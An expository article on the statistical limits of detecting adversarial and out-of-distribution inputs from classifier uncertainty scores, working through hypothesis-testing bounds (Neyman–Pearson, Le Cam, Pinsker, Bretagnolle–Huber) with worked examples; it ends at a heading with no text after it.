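# Statistical limits on detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs with uncertainty scores

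## What does it mean to detect unusual inputs with an uncertainty score?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or brain scans into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers today are neural networks. For each input, the network outputs a probability for every class, and these probabilities add up to one. It does this even when the input belongs to none of the classes. For example, a network trained to recognize the ten handwritten digits will still divide its probability among them when the picture shows a shoe.

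Uncertainty-based detection guards against unusual inputs. A second program, the detector, uses the network's output to compute an uncertainty score, a single number that is supposed to be high when the input is unlike anything in the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the input, and the operator can send it to a person or refuse to act on the prediction. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set the baseline with about the simplest method available, which takes the probability of the most likely class and treats a low value as a warning. Researchers have since proposed many other scores, but detectors still compare the score with a threshold as the last step.

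### A test between two distributions

The detector performs a hypothesis test. Let P0 be the distribution of normal inputs, the ones on which the developers trained the network and set the threshold, and let P1 be the distribution of unusual inputs. Given an input x, the detector must decide whether x came from P0 or P1. It can make a mistake by flagging a normal input or by passing an unusual one. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem this way. The usual rule, as given in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), is to flag x if S(x) ≥ λ, where S is the score and λ is the threshold.

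An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the training distribution and is not chosen to deceive the network. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues take P1 from other public collections. Some, such as CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of objects, are close to the training data. Others, which show digits, textures or scenery, are far from it.

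The operator partly decides which inputs P0 covers. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise surgical instruments in clear video frames and then showed it frames full of smoke. The instruments are the same, so the right answer is still among the network's classes. Such frames count as normal in what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection, but Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors, at least in medicine, to distinguish these frames from the training data. If P0 is the distribution of the training and calibration data, the smoky frames are unusual.

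Zhang and colleagues also formally define P1 as out-of-distribution if nearly all of its probability lies where P0 has practically none. This does not guarantee that perfect detection is possible, because the definition applies to pairs of an input and its label, and the detector never receives the label. A blurred wolf can look just like a blurred dog, so the two distributions may overlap on images even if they do not overlap on pairs.

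An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose, within a set limit, to make the network err. In *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the attacker starts from a normal input x with correct label c and looks for the change ζ that maximises the network's loss on x + ζ, subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ ε. A typical limit lets each pixel change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. P1 is the distribution produced by applying the attack to inputs from P0. It depends on the network as well as the attack, so retraining the network changes P1.

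### Two measures of how far distributions differ

How well a test can distinguish P0 from P1 depends on how different they are. We can define the two usual measures of this difference using a pair of coins. Coin A is fair, and coin B lands heads 80% of the time.

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a single flip, heads has probability 0.8 under B and 0.5 under A, so the total variation is 0.3. Total variation ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. "The detector flags this input" is also an event, so total variation limits the error rates of every detector.

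The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first of them:

KL(B ‖ A) = 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The order of the coins matters, so KL(A ‖ B), which is about 0.223, differs from KL(B ‖ A). KL divergence also has no upper limit. If coin B had two heads, KL(A ‖ B) would be infinite because A sometimes lands tails and B never does, but the total variation would be only 0.5.

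### The scores

Some scores need only one network, while others need an ensemble, which can be several networks trained separately or one network run several times with random parts switched off (dropout). Here p is one member's list of class probabilities, and q is the average of these lists over all members. H is the Shannon entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and largest when every class is equally likely.

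| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | the largest q(c) over the classes c |
| Predictive entropy | H(q) = −Σ q(c) log q(c) |
| Expected entropy | the average of H(p) over the members |
| Mutual information | H(q) minus the average of H(p) |

Maximum class probability measures confidence, so the detector flags inputs for which it is low, whereas it flags inputs for which predictive entropy is high. With two classes, the two scores rank inputs identically, but with more classes the rankings can differ. A prediction of 0.5 for each of two classes has the same maximum as a prediction of 0.5 for one class and 0.1 for each of five others, but the entropies are 0.69 and 1.50.

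*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple interpretation of mutual information for finite ensembles. If we pick a member of the ensemble at random and draw a class from its prediction, the score measures how much we learn from the class about which member we picked. If all members make the same prediction, we learn nothing and the score is zero.

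The same number is the members' average KL divergence from the mean prediction, an identity that Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, state for Bayesian models and *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) for finite ensembles. The proof takes three steps:

1. One member's divergence is KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log p(c) − Σ p(c) log q(c).
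2. Averaged over the members, Σ p(c) log p(c) becomes minus the expected entropy. In Σ p(c) log q(c) only p(c) varies between members, and its average is q(c), so this sum becomes Σ q(c) log q(c), which is −H(q).
3. The difference is H(q) minus the expected entropy, which is the mutual information.

An ensemble of two members and two classes shows how the scores differ (all entropies in nats):

| Predictions of the two members | Maximum class probability | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
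|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.50, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The mean prediction is an even split both when the two members are nearly certain of opposite classes and when each member predicts an even split. Maximum class probability and predictive entropy depend only on the mean, so they are the same in both cases, but mutual information differs. When the members disagree, it is 0.637, close to its maximum of log 2, or 0.693. Christensen and colleagues give the maximum as the logarithm of the number of classes or of members, whichever is smaller.

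A network can be unsure for different reasons. An input may be ambiguous, like a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, and more training data would not help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and expected entropy is meant to measure it. An input may also be unfamiliar, so that the training data did not determine what the network should answer. This is epistemic uncertainty, and mutual information is meant to measure it, on the theory that ensemble members trained on the same data agree where the data were plentiful and disagree elsewhere. Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that it cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty by itself.

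Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, tried this on handwritten digits, mixing pairs of them in two ways. Blending the pixels gave superimposed images that look like no real digit, while blending the digits' representations inside a model trained to generate digits gave plausible but ambiguous ones. Predictive entropy rose for both kinds of mixture. Mutual information peaked for the superimposed images and stayed roughly flat for the plausible digits, which is how a detector of unfamiliar inputs should behave.

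The last row of the table is a problem for detection because a confident mean prediction makes both scores low. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, and expected entropy is never negative, so mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. Smith and Gal note that attacks tend to lower the entropy because they raise the probability of a wrong class.

### Error rates

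The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of unusual inputs that it flags, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. The operator can fix the false-alarm rate at 5% without knowing P1, by scoring a set of fresh normal inputs and putting the threshold where 5% of them exceed it.

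A detector's false-alarm and detection rates don't depend on how common unusual inputs are, but the share of its flags that are correct does. If a thousand of a million inputs are unusual, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate raises 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about one flag in twelve is correct.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a random unusual input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counted as half. If three normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two unusual ones score 0.3 and 0.5, the unusual input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

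Detection depends only on how the score ranks inputs, so a score can be badly off in absolute terms and still work. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, which gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. That is far too high for inputs that contain no digit, but most real digits received an even higher probability, and the AUROC was 0.90.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score rates unusual inputs as less uncertain than normal ones more often than not. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested maximum class probability as a score on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.89 for detecting images of house numbers and 0.85 for CIFAR-100 images. For adversarial images, it was 0.37 when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 and 0.02 at 8/255, where the networks were almost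 always more confident about an attacked image than about a normal one.

Many papers also report the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, but the meaning of this figure depends on which class counts as positive, so the reader has to check. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), for example, cut the rate from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of image collections in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Zhang and colleagues treat unusual inputs as positive, so the figure is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of them. The first version of the same benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat normal inputs as positive, so the figure is the miss rate at the threshold that passes 95% of normal inputs. Gutbrod and colleagues call unusual inputs positive but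 set the threshold by the normal ones.

The two readings can give very different results. Suppose that 10% of normal images are blurry and score above every unusual image, while the other 90% score below every unusual image. A threshold that catches 95% of the unusual images also flags the blurry normal ones, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. To pass 95% of the normal images, the threshold has to sit among the blurry ones, above every unusual image, so the miss rate is 100%. The AUROC is 0.90 under both readings because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, it does not change when the classes swap names and the score changes sign.

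### One input or a batch

Another kind of test judges a batch of recent inputs together, rather than one input at a time, by comparing the batch with a reference set of normal inputs. Zhou and colleagues use the null hypothesis that the batch and the reference set come from the same distribution, so a false alarm means flagging a batch of normal inputs.

Testing inputs in batches provides more evidence than testing them one at a time, much as a hundred flips can expose a biased coin that one flip would not. In Zhou and colleagues' measurements, an earlier test of this kind caught 59% of adversarial batches of 20 images and 91% of batches of 100. However, the test doesn't show whether any particular input is unusual, and a harmless change in the stream, such as new lighting, can also trigger it. A detection rate for batches is therefore not comparable with a detection rate for single inputs.

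### Three assumptions

The simplest theory of detection assumes that P1 is known. In practice, as Paplhám and colleagues note, researchers know neither density and have only samples. The figures from Kalita and Singh show how much knowing P1 matters. A defender who knew to expect only the strongest attack in their study could flag the most confident predictions instead of the least confident ones, raising the AUROC from 0.02 to 0.98. The same reversed rule would score 0.11 against images of house numbers.

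The theory also assumes that P0 is known and stable. In practice, an operator must set the threshold from a finite sample of normal inputs, and P0 can change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

Finally, it assumes that nobody chooses inputs in response to the detector. The attacks in Kalita and Singh's comparison were designed to fool only the classifier, and Kalita and Singh call success against such attacks weak evidence. An adaptive attacker knows the detector's score and threshold, and searches for an input that the network misclassifies and the detector accepts.

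## What is the lowest error possible when both distributions are known?

Even a defender who knows P0 and P1 exactly and can compute the density of any input under each will make mistakes if the distributions overlap, because some inputs could have come from either one. Hypothesis-testing theory gives the lowest error rates possible in this ideal case. Defenders who know less face the same limits and usually do worse.

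The limits are easy to compute for two bell curves. Let each input be a single number x. Ordinary inputs follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unusual inputs follow N(2,1), the same curve shifted two units to the right.

### The best test

The likelihood ratio of an input, L(x) = p1(x)/p0(x), is its density under P1 divided by its density under P0. For the two bell curves, L(x) = e^(2x − 2). It equals 1 at x = 1, halfway between the means, and increases with x.

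Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved the Neyman–Pearson lemma in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It shows that a detector that flags an input when its likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold k has the highest detection rate possible at its false-alarm rate.

The defender can tolerate a certain false-alarm rate. Flagging any group of inputs raises both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, and the likelihood ratio is the increase in detection per unit increase in false alarms. Under the lemma, the defender should therefore flag the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio first and stop when the false-alarm rate reaches the limit.

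The proof compares the set A of inputs flagged by the likelihood-ratio test with the set B flagged by some other detector whose false-alarm rate is no higher.

1. Both detectors flag the inputs that A and B share. Taking these away leaves the inputs in A only and the inputs in B only, and P0(A only) ≥ P0(B only).
2. Every input in A only has p1 > k·p0, so P1(A only) ≥ k·P0(A only).
3. Every input in B only has p1 ≤ k·p0, so k·P0(B only) ≥ P1(B only).
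4. Together, these inequalities give P1(A only) ≥ P1(B only). Adding the shared inputs back to both sides gives P1(A) ≥ P1(B), so A has at least as high a detection rate.

When many inputs have the same likelihood ratio, the detector may have to flag some of them at random to reach a given false-alarm rate. Suppose flips of the fair coin A are normal and flips of coin B, which lands heads 80% of the time, are unusual. A detector that flags every head has a false-alarm rate of 50% and a detection rate of 80%. To bring false alarms down to 5%, it can flag one head in ten at random, which detects 8% of coin B's flips.

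For the bell curves, L(x) grows with x, so the best detector flags large values of x. Neyman and Pearson also worked through this kind of test. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 1.645 standard deviations above the mean of the normal inputs. An input from N(2,1) exceeds 1.645 with probability 63.9%, so even a defender who knows both distributions perfectly misses 36.1% of the unusual inputs.

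Neyman and Pearson also showed how much a poor choice of statistic can raise the rate of missed detections. In one of their examples, a statistician has five measurements, knows their true mean and wants to test whether their spread has grown. The best test uses the squared distances from the known mean, but Neyman and Pearson thought statisticians had often used the sample variance, which measures distances from the sample's own mean. If the standard deviation has doubled and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the best test misses the change 42% of the time and the variance test 49%.

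For OOD detection, Paplhám and colleagues point out that the optimal score is the likelihood ratio, which does not depend on the loss on the classifier's own task. A classifier's uncertainty about the class can therefore predict its mistakes very well and still rank OOD inputs badly. A detector that uses only an uncertainty score reaches the Neyman–Pearson limit if the score ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

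Neyman and Pearson leave the choice of false-alarm rate to the investigator, since their lemma doesn't determine it. They compare the choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the consequences.

### The smallest sum of errors

The false-alarm rate and the miss rate can be combined into a single number by adding them. If a detector flags the set A, the sum is

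P0(A) + 1 − P1(A) = 1 − [P1(A) − P0(A)].

By the definition of total variation, the difference in brackets is at most TV. The likelihood-ratio test with k = 1 reaches this maximum. It flags exactly the inputs with p1 > p0, so it includes everything that increases the difference and nothing that reduces it. Therefore

smallest possible (false-alarm rate + miss rate) = 1 − TV.

This is Le Cam's identity. Mazumdar (2016) states it for two distributions that are equally likely to produce the input, in which case the lowest probability of a mistake is half as large, ½ − ½TV. The proof in *Hypothesis testing and Le Cam's method* (Kandasamy, Bai and Fu, 2023) also shows that 1 − TV is the overlap of the distributions, the area under both density curves.

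For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means s apart, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) give the total variation as 1 − 2Q(s/2), where Q(z) is the probability that a draw from N(0,1) exceeds z. When s = 2, the total variation is 0.683, so the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 0.317. The defender reaches it with a threshold at x = 1, midway between the means, where both error rates are 15.9%.

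The identity also limits the detection rate at any false-alarm rate:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV.

The table compares this limit with the best detector for the two bell curves.

| Threshold on x | False-alarm rate | Best detection rate | False-alarm rate + TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 63.9% | 73.3% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| 3.090 | 0.1% | 13.8% | 68.4% |

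The limit is exact at x = 1 but very loose at low false-alarm rates, where a useful detector usually has to work.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) apply the inequality to plagiarism detection. They suggest that a detector should catch 90% of machine-written texts while flagging no more than 1% of human ones. The detection rate then exceeds the false-alarm rate by at least 0.89, so TV must be at least 0.89, which means the distributions can overlap by at most 11%.

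Catching 90% of unusual inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate requires a total variation of at least 0.89, but that may not be enough. Two bell curves of equal width with a total variation of 0.89 have means about 3.2 standard deviations apart, and the best detector catches only 81% of unusual inputs at that false-alarm rate. To catch 90%, the means must be about 3.6 standard deviations apart, which gives a total variation of 0.93.

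### The highest possible AUROC

The detection rate can exceed neither the false-alarm rate plus TV nor 1. The curve whose area is the AUROC must therefore stay below a line that starts at height TV, rises with slope 1 and becomes flat when it reaches 1. Write f for the false-alarm rate. The line reaches 1 at f = 1 − TV, so the area under it is

Integrating f + TV over f from 0 to 1 − TV, then adding TV, gives (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

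Sadasivan and colleagues state this bound for any two distributions:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The right-hand side also equals 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which makes it easier to find the total variation needed for a given AUROC. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a total variation of at least 0.55, and an AUROC of 0.99 requires at least 0.86.

For the bell curves, the bound on AUROC is 0.950, but the best possible AUROC is 0.921, the probability that a draw from N(2,1) exceeds a draw from N(0,1). The bound is higher because it assumes the best detector reaches the limit at every false-alarm rate, while the detector actually reaches it only at a rate of 15.9%.

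The bound is tight when the best detector's curve follows the limiting line all the way. *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds* (2016) notes that the slope of the curve at each threshold is the likelihood ratio. The limiting line starts vertical, then has slope 1 and finally slope 0, so a tight bound requires some inputs that only P1 produces, some that both distributions produce with equal density, and some that only P0 produces. Sadasivan and colleagues construct such a P1 for a given P0, assuming there are some inputs that P0 never produces.

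For example, suppose that 30% of unusual images are in a format that normal images never have, 30% of normal images are in a format that unusual images never have, and the remaining 70% of each look the same. The total variation is 0.3. The best detector ranks the first group highest and the second lowest, and can do no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC is 0.755, which equals the bound.

The same curve also gives a minimum AUROC for the best detector. The curve for the likelihood-ratio test is concave, meaning that it never bends upward, and it touches the limiting line at some point, so it lies on or above the two straight segments that join this point to the corners (0,0) and (1,1). The area under those segments is (1 + TV)/2, which is 0.841 for the bell curves. The single coin flip, with a total variation of 0.3, has a best AUROC equal to its minimum of 0.65. The images have the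 same total variation but a best AUROC of 0.755, so total variation alone does not determine the best AUROC.

### Bounds from KL divergence

Total variation can be hard to compute even when both densities have simple formulas. KL divergence is often easier, partly because it adds up over independent inputs, which also makes it useful for studying batches. Two inequalities convert KL divergence into an upper limit on total variation, and therefore on detection performance.

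Pinsker's inequality is

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

Its proof starts with the set A that the best detector flags. Let a = P1(A) and b = P0(A), so that a − b = TV. Recording only whether each input is in A can't increase the KL divergence, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two-valued variables with probabilities a and b. Define g(a) as their KL divergence minus 2(a − b)², with b fixed. Both g and its slope are zero at a = b. Its second derivative is 1/(a(1 − a)) − 4, which is never negative because a(1 − a) is at most 1/4. So g is never negative, and KL ≥ 2TV².

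Pinsker's inequality is useful when the distributions are close. If KL is 0.02 nats, for example, TV is at most 0.1, so no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than ten percentage points. But the bound on TV reaches 1 when KL is 2 nats, and it gives no information from that point on, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes. The KL divergence between the two bell curves is half the squared distance between their means, or 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality therefore gives no limit on detection in the example, even though the lowest possible error sum is 0.317.

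The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still works at large KL divergences:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

A weaker form gives the error sum directly:

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ½e^(−KL).

Kandasamy and colleagues prove the weaker form, and the stronger form also follows from their argument. Their proof uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient ρ = ∫√(p0·p1), another measure of overlap, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no inputs.

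1. Let m = 1 − TV be the area under the lower of the two density curves at each point. The two densities have a total area of 2, so the area under the higher curve is 2 − m.
2. At each input, p0·p1 is the product of the lower density and the higher one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ρ² ≤ m(2 − m), which equals 1 − TV².
3. The coefficient ρ is the average of √L over normal inputs. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at least e^(−KL(P0‖P1)/2), so ρ² ≥ e^(−KL).
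4. Combining the two steps gives 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL), which is the first form. Since 2 − m is at most 2, it also follows that m ≥ ½e^(−KL), which is the second.

For the bell curves, the second form shows that the error sum is at least 0.068. This bound is weak, since the actual minimum is more than four times as high. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) raises the factor ½ to e^(−1/e), or about 0.69. Stopping at step 2 gives an even tighter bound, because converting ρ, which is 0.607 here, to a KL divergence loses information.

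| Method | Lower bound on the error sum for the bell curves |
|---|---|
| Exact, from TV | 0.317 |
| Bhattacharyya coefficient | 0.205 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber with the factor e^(−1/e) | 0.094 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber, square-root form | 0.070 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber with the factor ½ | 0.068 |
| Pinsker | 0 |

According to *On $f$-Divergences* (2018), the square-root form of Bretagnolle–Huber gives a tighter bound than Pinsker's inequality when KL exceeds about 1.594 nats, and a looser one below that. Bretagnolle–Huber gives a nonzero lower bound on the error sum whenever KL is finite, but at 10 nats the bound from the factor-½ form is only about 0.00002.

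Neither inequality gives a useful bound when the KL divergence is infinite. Swapping the two distributions sometimes gives a finite divergence, and the resulting bound still applies because total variation is the same in either order. For the fair coin and the two-headed one, the finite divergence is 0.693, so Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ 0.589, not far above the true value of 0.5. If each distribution produces some inputs that the other never does, both divergences are infinite and neither order gives a useful bound.

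A large KL divergence doesn't show that detection is easy. Suppose that 99% of unusual inputs come from P0 itself and the other 1% are of a kind that P0 never produces. KL(P1 ‖ P0) is infinite because of that 1%, but the total variation is only 0.01, so the best detector is barely better than guessing. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, unlike KL, limits the error sum from both sides. *Detecting weighted hidden cliques* (2025) gives the range as

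1 − √(1 − ρ²) ≤ smallest error sum ≤ ρ.

For the bell curves, this puts the smallest error sum between 0.205 and 0.607. The coefficient also gives an upper bound on the AUROC. *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) credits this bound to Shapiro. It has the same form as Sadasivan and colleagues' bound, with √(1 − ρ²) in place of TV. For the bell curves it is 0.979, compared with 0.950 from the total variation.

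### When unusual inputs are rare

Even the best possible detector can raise mostly false alarms when unusual inputs are rare. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is unusual and that the defender uses the best detector for the bell curves at a 5% false-alarm rate. Among a million inputs, the detector correctly flags about 639 of the 1,000 unusual ones and wrongly flags 49,950 normal ones, so only about 1.3% of its flags are correct.

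Cowan (2026), in a lecture for particle physicists, calls this share the purity of the selected sample and also uses an event that occurs once in a thousand times. The calculation follows from Bayes' theorem:

odds that a flag is right = odds that an input is unusual × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

Here the odds that an input is unusual are 1 to 999, and the detection rate is about 12.8 times the false-alarm rate. Raising the threshold makes a larger share of flags right, but the detector then misses more unusual inputs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, about 3.6% of flags are right. For half of them to be right, the threshold has to be near x = 4.18, where the detector catches only about 1.5% of unusual inputs. No other score can improve this trade-off, because x already ranks inputs by their likelihood ratio.

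The total number of mistakes can also be a misleading target. To minimise it, the detector should flag an input only if it is more likely to be unusual than normal, which requires a likelihood ratio above 999, or x above about 4.45. That detector misses more than 99% of unusual inputs and makes almost as many mistakes as one that never flags anything. An operator who cares more about missed attacks than false alarms should weight the two errors differently, which changes the threshold but not the ranking of inputs.

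### Why the limits are hard to apply

The limits hold for every detector that judges one input at a time, whatever its network, score, training or computing power, because any such detector is a rule for which inputs to flag. But they apply only to one pair of distributions and to the information in x. If the detector is also given an image's source, for example, the relevant distributions are those of image and source together, and their total variation may be larger. Retraining a classifier can also change the limit for adversarial inputs, because it changes P1.

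Some detectors that exist in theory would take too long to run. Sadasivan and colleagues give the example of a language model that chooses its words with a pseudorandom number generator. This is a program that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Such a model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so its total variation from human writing is almost 1 and the AUROC bound rules out almost nothing. But a detector would have to recognise which texts the generator can produce, and this may be infeasible without the seed. They therefore define a computational total variation, which considers only events that a program can check in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The same proof then bounds the AUROC of every detector that runs in polynomial time.

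In practice, the total variation is rarely known for real images or text. A 32-by-32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are far too many possible images to estimate each one's probability by counting. Two collections of photographs usually have no image in common, so counting would put their total variation at 1 even if they came from the same source.

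Sadasivan and colleagues made counting possible for text by sorting tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model uses) into five groups and comparing the sequences of groups. The estimated total variation between human web text and model output was lower for larger versions of GPT-2. But merging tokens can only reduce the total variation, so apart from sampling error the estimates are too low for the full text. A detector that uses the actual words could therefore exceed an AUROC limit computed from these estimates.

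The total variation is at least a detector's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, so measured error rates can show that it is large. For example, in Kalita and Singh's comparison, the reversed confidence score had an AUROC of 0.98, which implies a total variation of about 0.8 or more between attacked and normal images, even though the original score did far worse than guessing. A detector's failure is therefore no evidence that the distributions are close, because the defender may be using the wrong score.

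## How much is lost when the detector sees only an uncertainty score?

Many different images get the same uncertainty score, and a detector that uses only the score has to treat them alike. The limits on a detector that uses the whole input still apply to it, and its best possible performance is lower.

### The data-processing inequality

Let S be the score. For any set B of score values, let A be the set of inputs whose scores fall in B. "The score is in B" and "the input is in A" are the same event, so

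P1(S in B) − P0(S in B) = P1(A) − P0(A) ≤ TV.

This holds for every B. The largest value of the left-hand side is the total variation between the score's distributions on unusual and normal inputs. Call it TV(S). Then

TV(S) ≤ TV.

A score can also be random, as with dropout, where the same image gets a slightly different score each time. Let φ(x) be the probability that the score of input x falls in B. The left-hand side is then the integral of φ(x)·(p1(x) − p0(x)). Since φ lies between 0 and 1, the integral is largest when φ is 1 wherever p1 exceeds p0 and 0 elsewhere. Its value is then TV, so the left-hand side can't exceed TV for a random score either.

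This is the data-processing inequality. Luccioli (2025), in *Information theory in Lean*, puts it in plain words: processing data from two distributions cannot make the distributions easier to distinguish. The same is true of KL divergence, in either order:

KL(S) ≤ KL.

When the score is a deterministic function of the input, the chain rule for KL divergence gives the exact loss. It splits KL(P1 ‖ P0), the divergence of the unusual inputs' distribution from the normal inputs' distribution, into two terms. The first is the same divergence computed on the scores alone. The second is the divergence between unusual and normal inputs that have the same score, averaged over the scores of unusual inputs. A detector that sees only the score loses the second term.

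Le Cam's identity applies to the score S as well as the input, so no detector that uses only S can have an error sum below 1 − TV(S). The earlier AUROC bounds also apply to S.

*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) surveys results showing that some channels lose at least a fixed share of the total variation between any two distributions. These results don't help with a deterministic score, because two inputs with different scores remain perfectly distinguishable. How much total variation such a score loses depends on P0 and P1.

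### An example with four kinds of input

Suppose every input belongs to one of four cells. The network is confident about inputs in cells a and d and unsure about inputs in b and c.

| Cell | Prediction | P0 | P1 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | confident | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1/7 |
| b | ambiguous | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| c | ambiguous | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| d | confident | 0 | 0.5 | infinite |

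A detector that sees the cell should flag c and d, where P1 is larger than P0. It then flags 10% of normal inputs and misses 20% of unusual ones.

Now suppose the detector sees only whether the entropy is high (b or c) or low (a or d). High entropy has probability 0.3 under P0 and 0.4 under P1. Flagging high-entropy inputs gives a false-alarm rate of 30% and a miss rate of 60%, and no other rule based on this score has a smaller sum of the two error rates.

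| | Detector sees the cell | Detector sees only high or low entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Smallest error sum | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Best AUROC | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Best detection rate at 5% false alarms | 65% | 6.7% |
| KL(P0 ‖ P1), in nats | 1.39 | 0.02 |

Most of the loss comes from giving a and d the same score. Every input in d is unusual, so flagging d would cause no false alarms. But a is the most common kind of normal input, and no threshold can flag d without also flagging a.

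### When a threshold loses nothing

Thresholding a score S is as good as thresholding the likelihood ratio L if L is a non-decreasing function of S. The inputs with L above a given value are then exactly the inputs with S above some threshold, so the score can reproduce every test in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking* (2021) likewise describes the most accurate scores as increasing transformations of the likelihood ratio.

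The function g may be flat in places, so that inputs with different scores have the same likelihood ratio. This does no harm, because among these inputs the score has the same distribution for normal and unusual ones, so ranking them by score is no better or worse than breaking ties at random. Requiring two scores to have the same AUROC for every possible pair of distributions is a stricter demand, and Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that it is met only if one score is a strictly increasing function of the other.

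A score can fail the condition in two ways. It can give the same value to inputs with different likelihood ratios, as in the four-cell example, which lowers the best performance that any rule using the score can achieve. Or it can keep the information but put the inputs in the wrong order, so that a threshold on the score performs badly even though another rule using the same score would perform well.

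The score ranks inputs in the wrong order if P1 in the four cells changes to (0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.8) and P0 stays the same. The total variation of the input rises to 0.8, so a detector that sees the cells does better than before. But high entropy now has probability 0.3 for normal inputs and 0.1 for unusual ones, so a detector that flags high entropy has an error sum of 1.2, worse than the 1.0 of random flagging, and an AUROC of 0.40. Flagging low entropy instead would give an error sum of 0.8. The score is more informative than in the original example, since TV(S) is now 0.2, but a defender who expects unusual inputs to be uncertain uses it in the wrong direction.

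Sometimes neither flagging high entropy nor flagging low entropy reliably separates unusual inputs from normal ones. If all normal inputs have medium entropy while half of the unusual ones have low entropy and half have high, the AUROC is 0.5. But TV(S) is 1, because a rule that flags both extremes would make no mistakes.

Mutual information can also be lower for OOD inputs than for in-distribution ones. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compared ordinary supervised training with semi-supervised training, in which the network also learns from unlabelled inputs. The test used 49,950 unlabelled images, half of them OOD. The OOD images had higher mutual information after supervised training, as expected in theory, but lower mutual information after semi-supervised training, probably because training on unlabelled inputs had made the network confident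 about them.

### Why entropy need not follow the likelihood ratio

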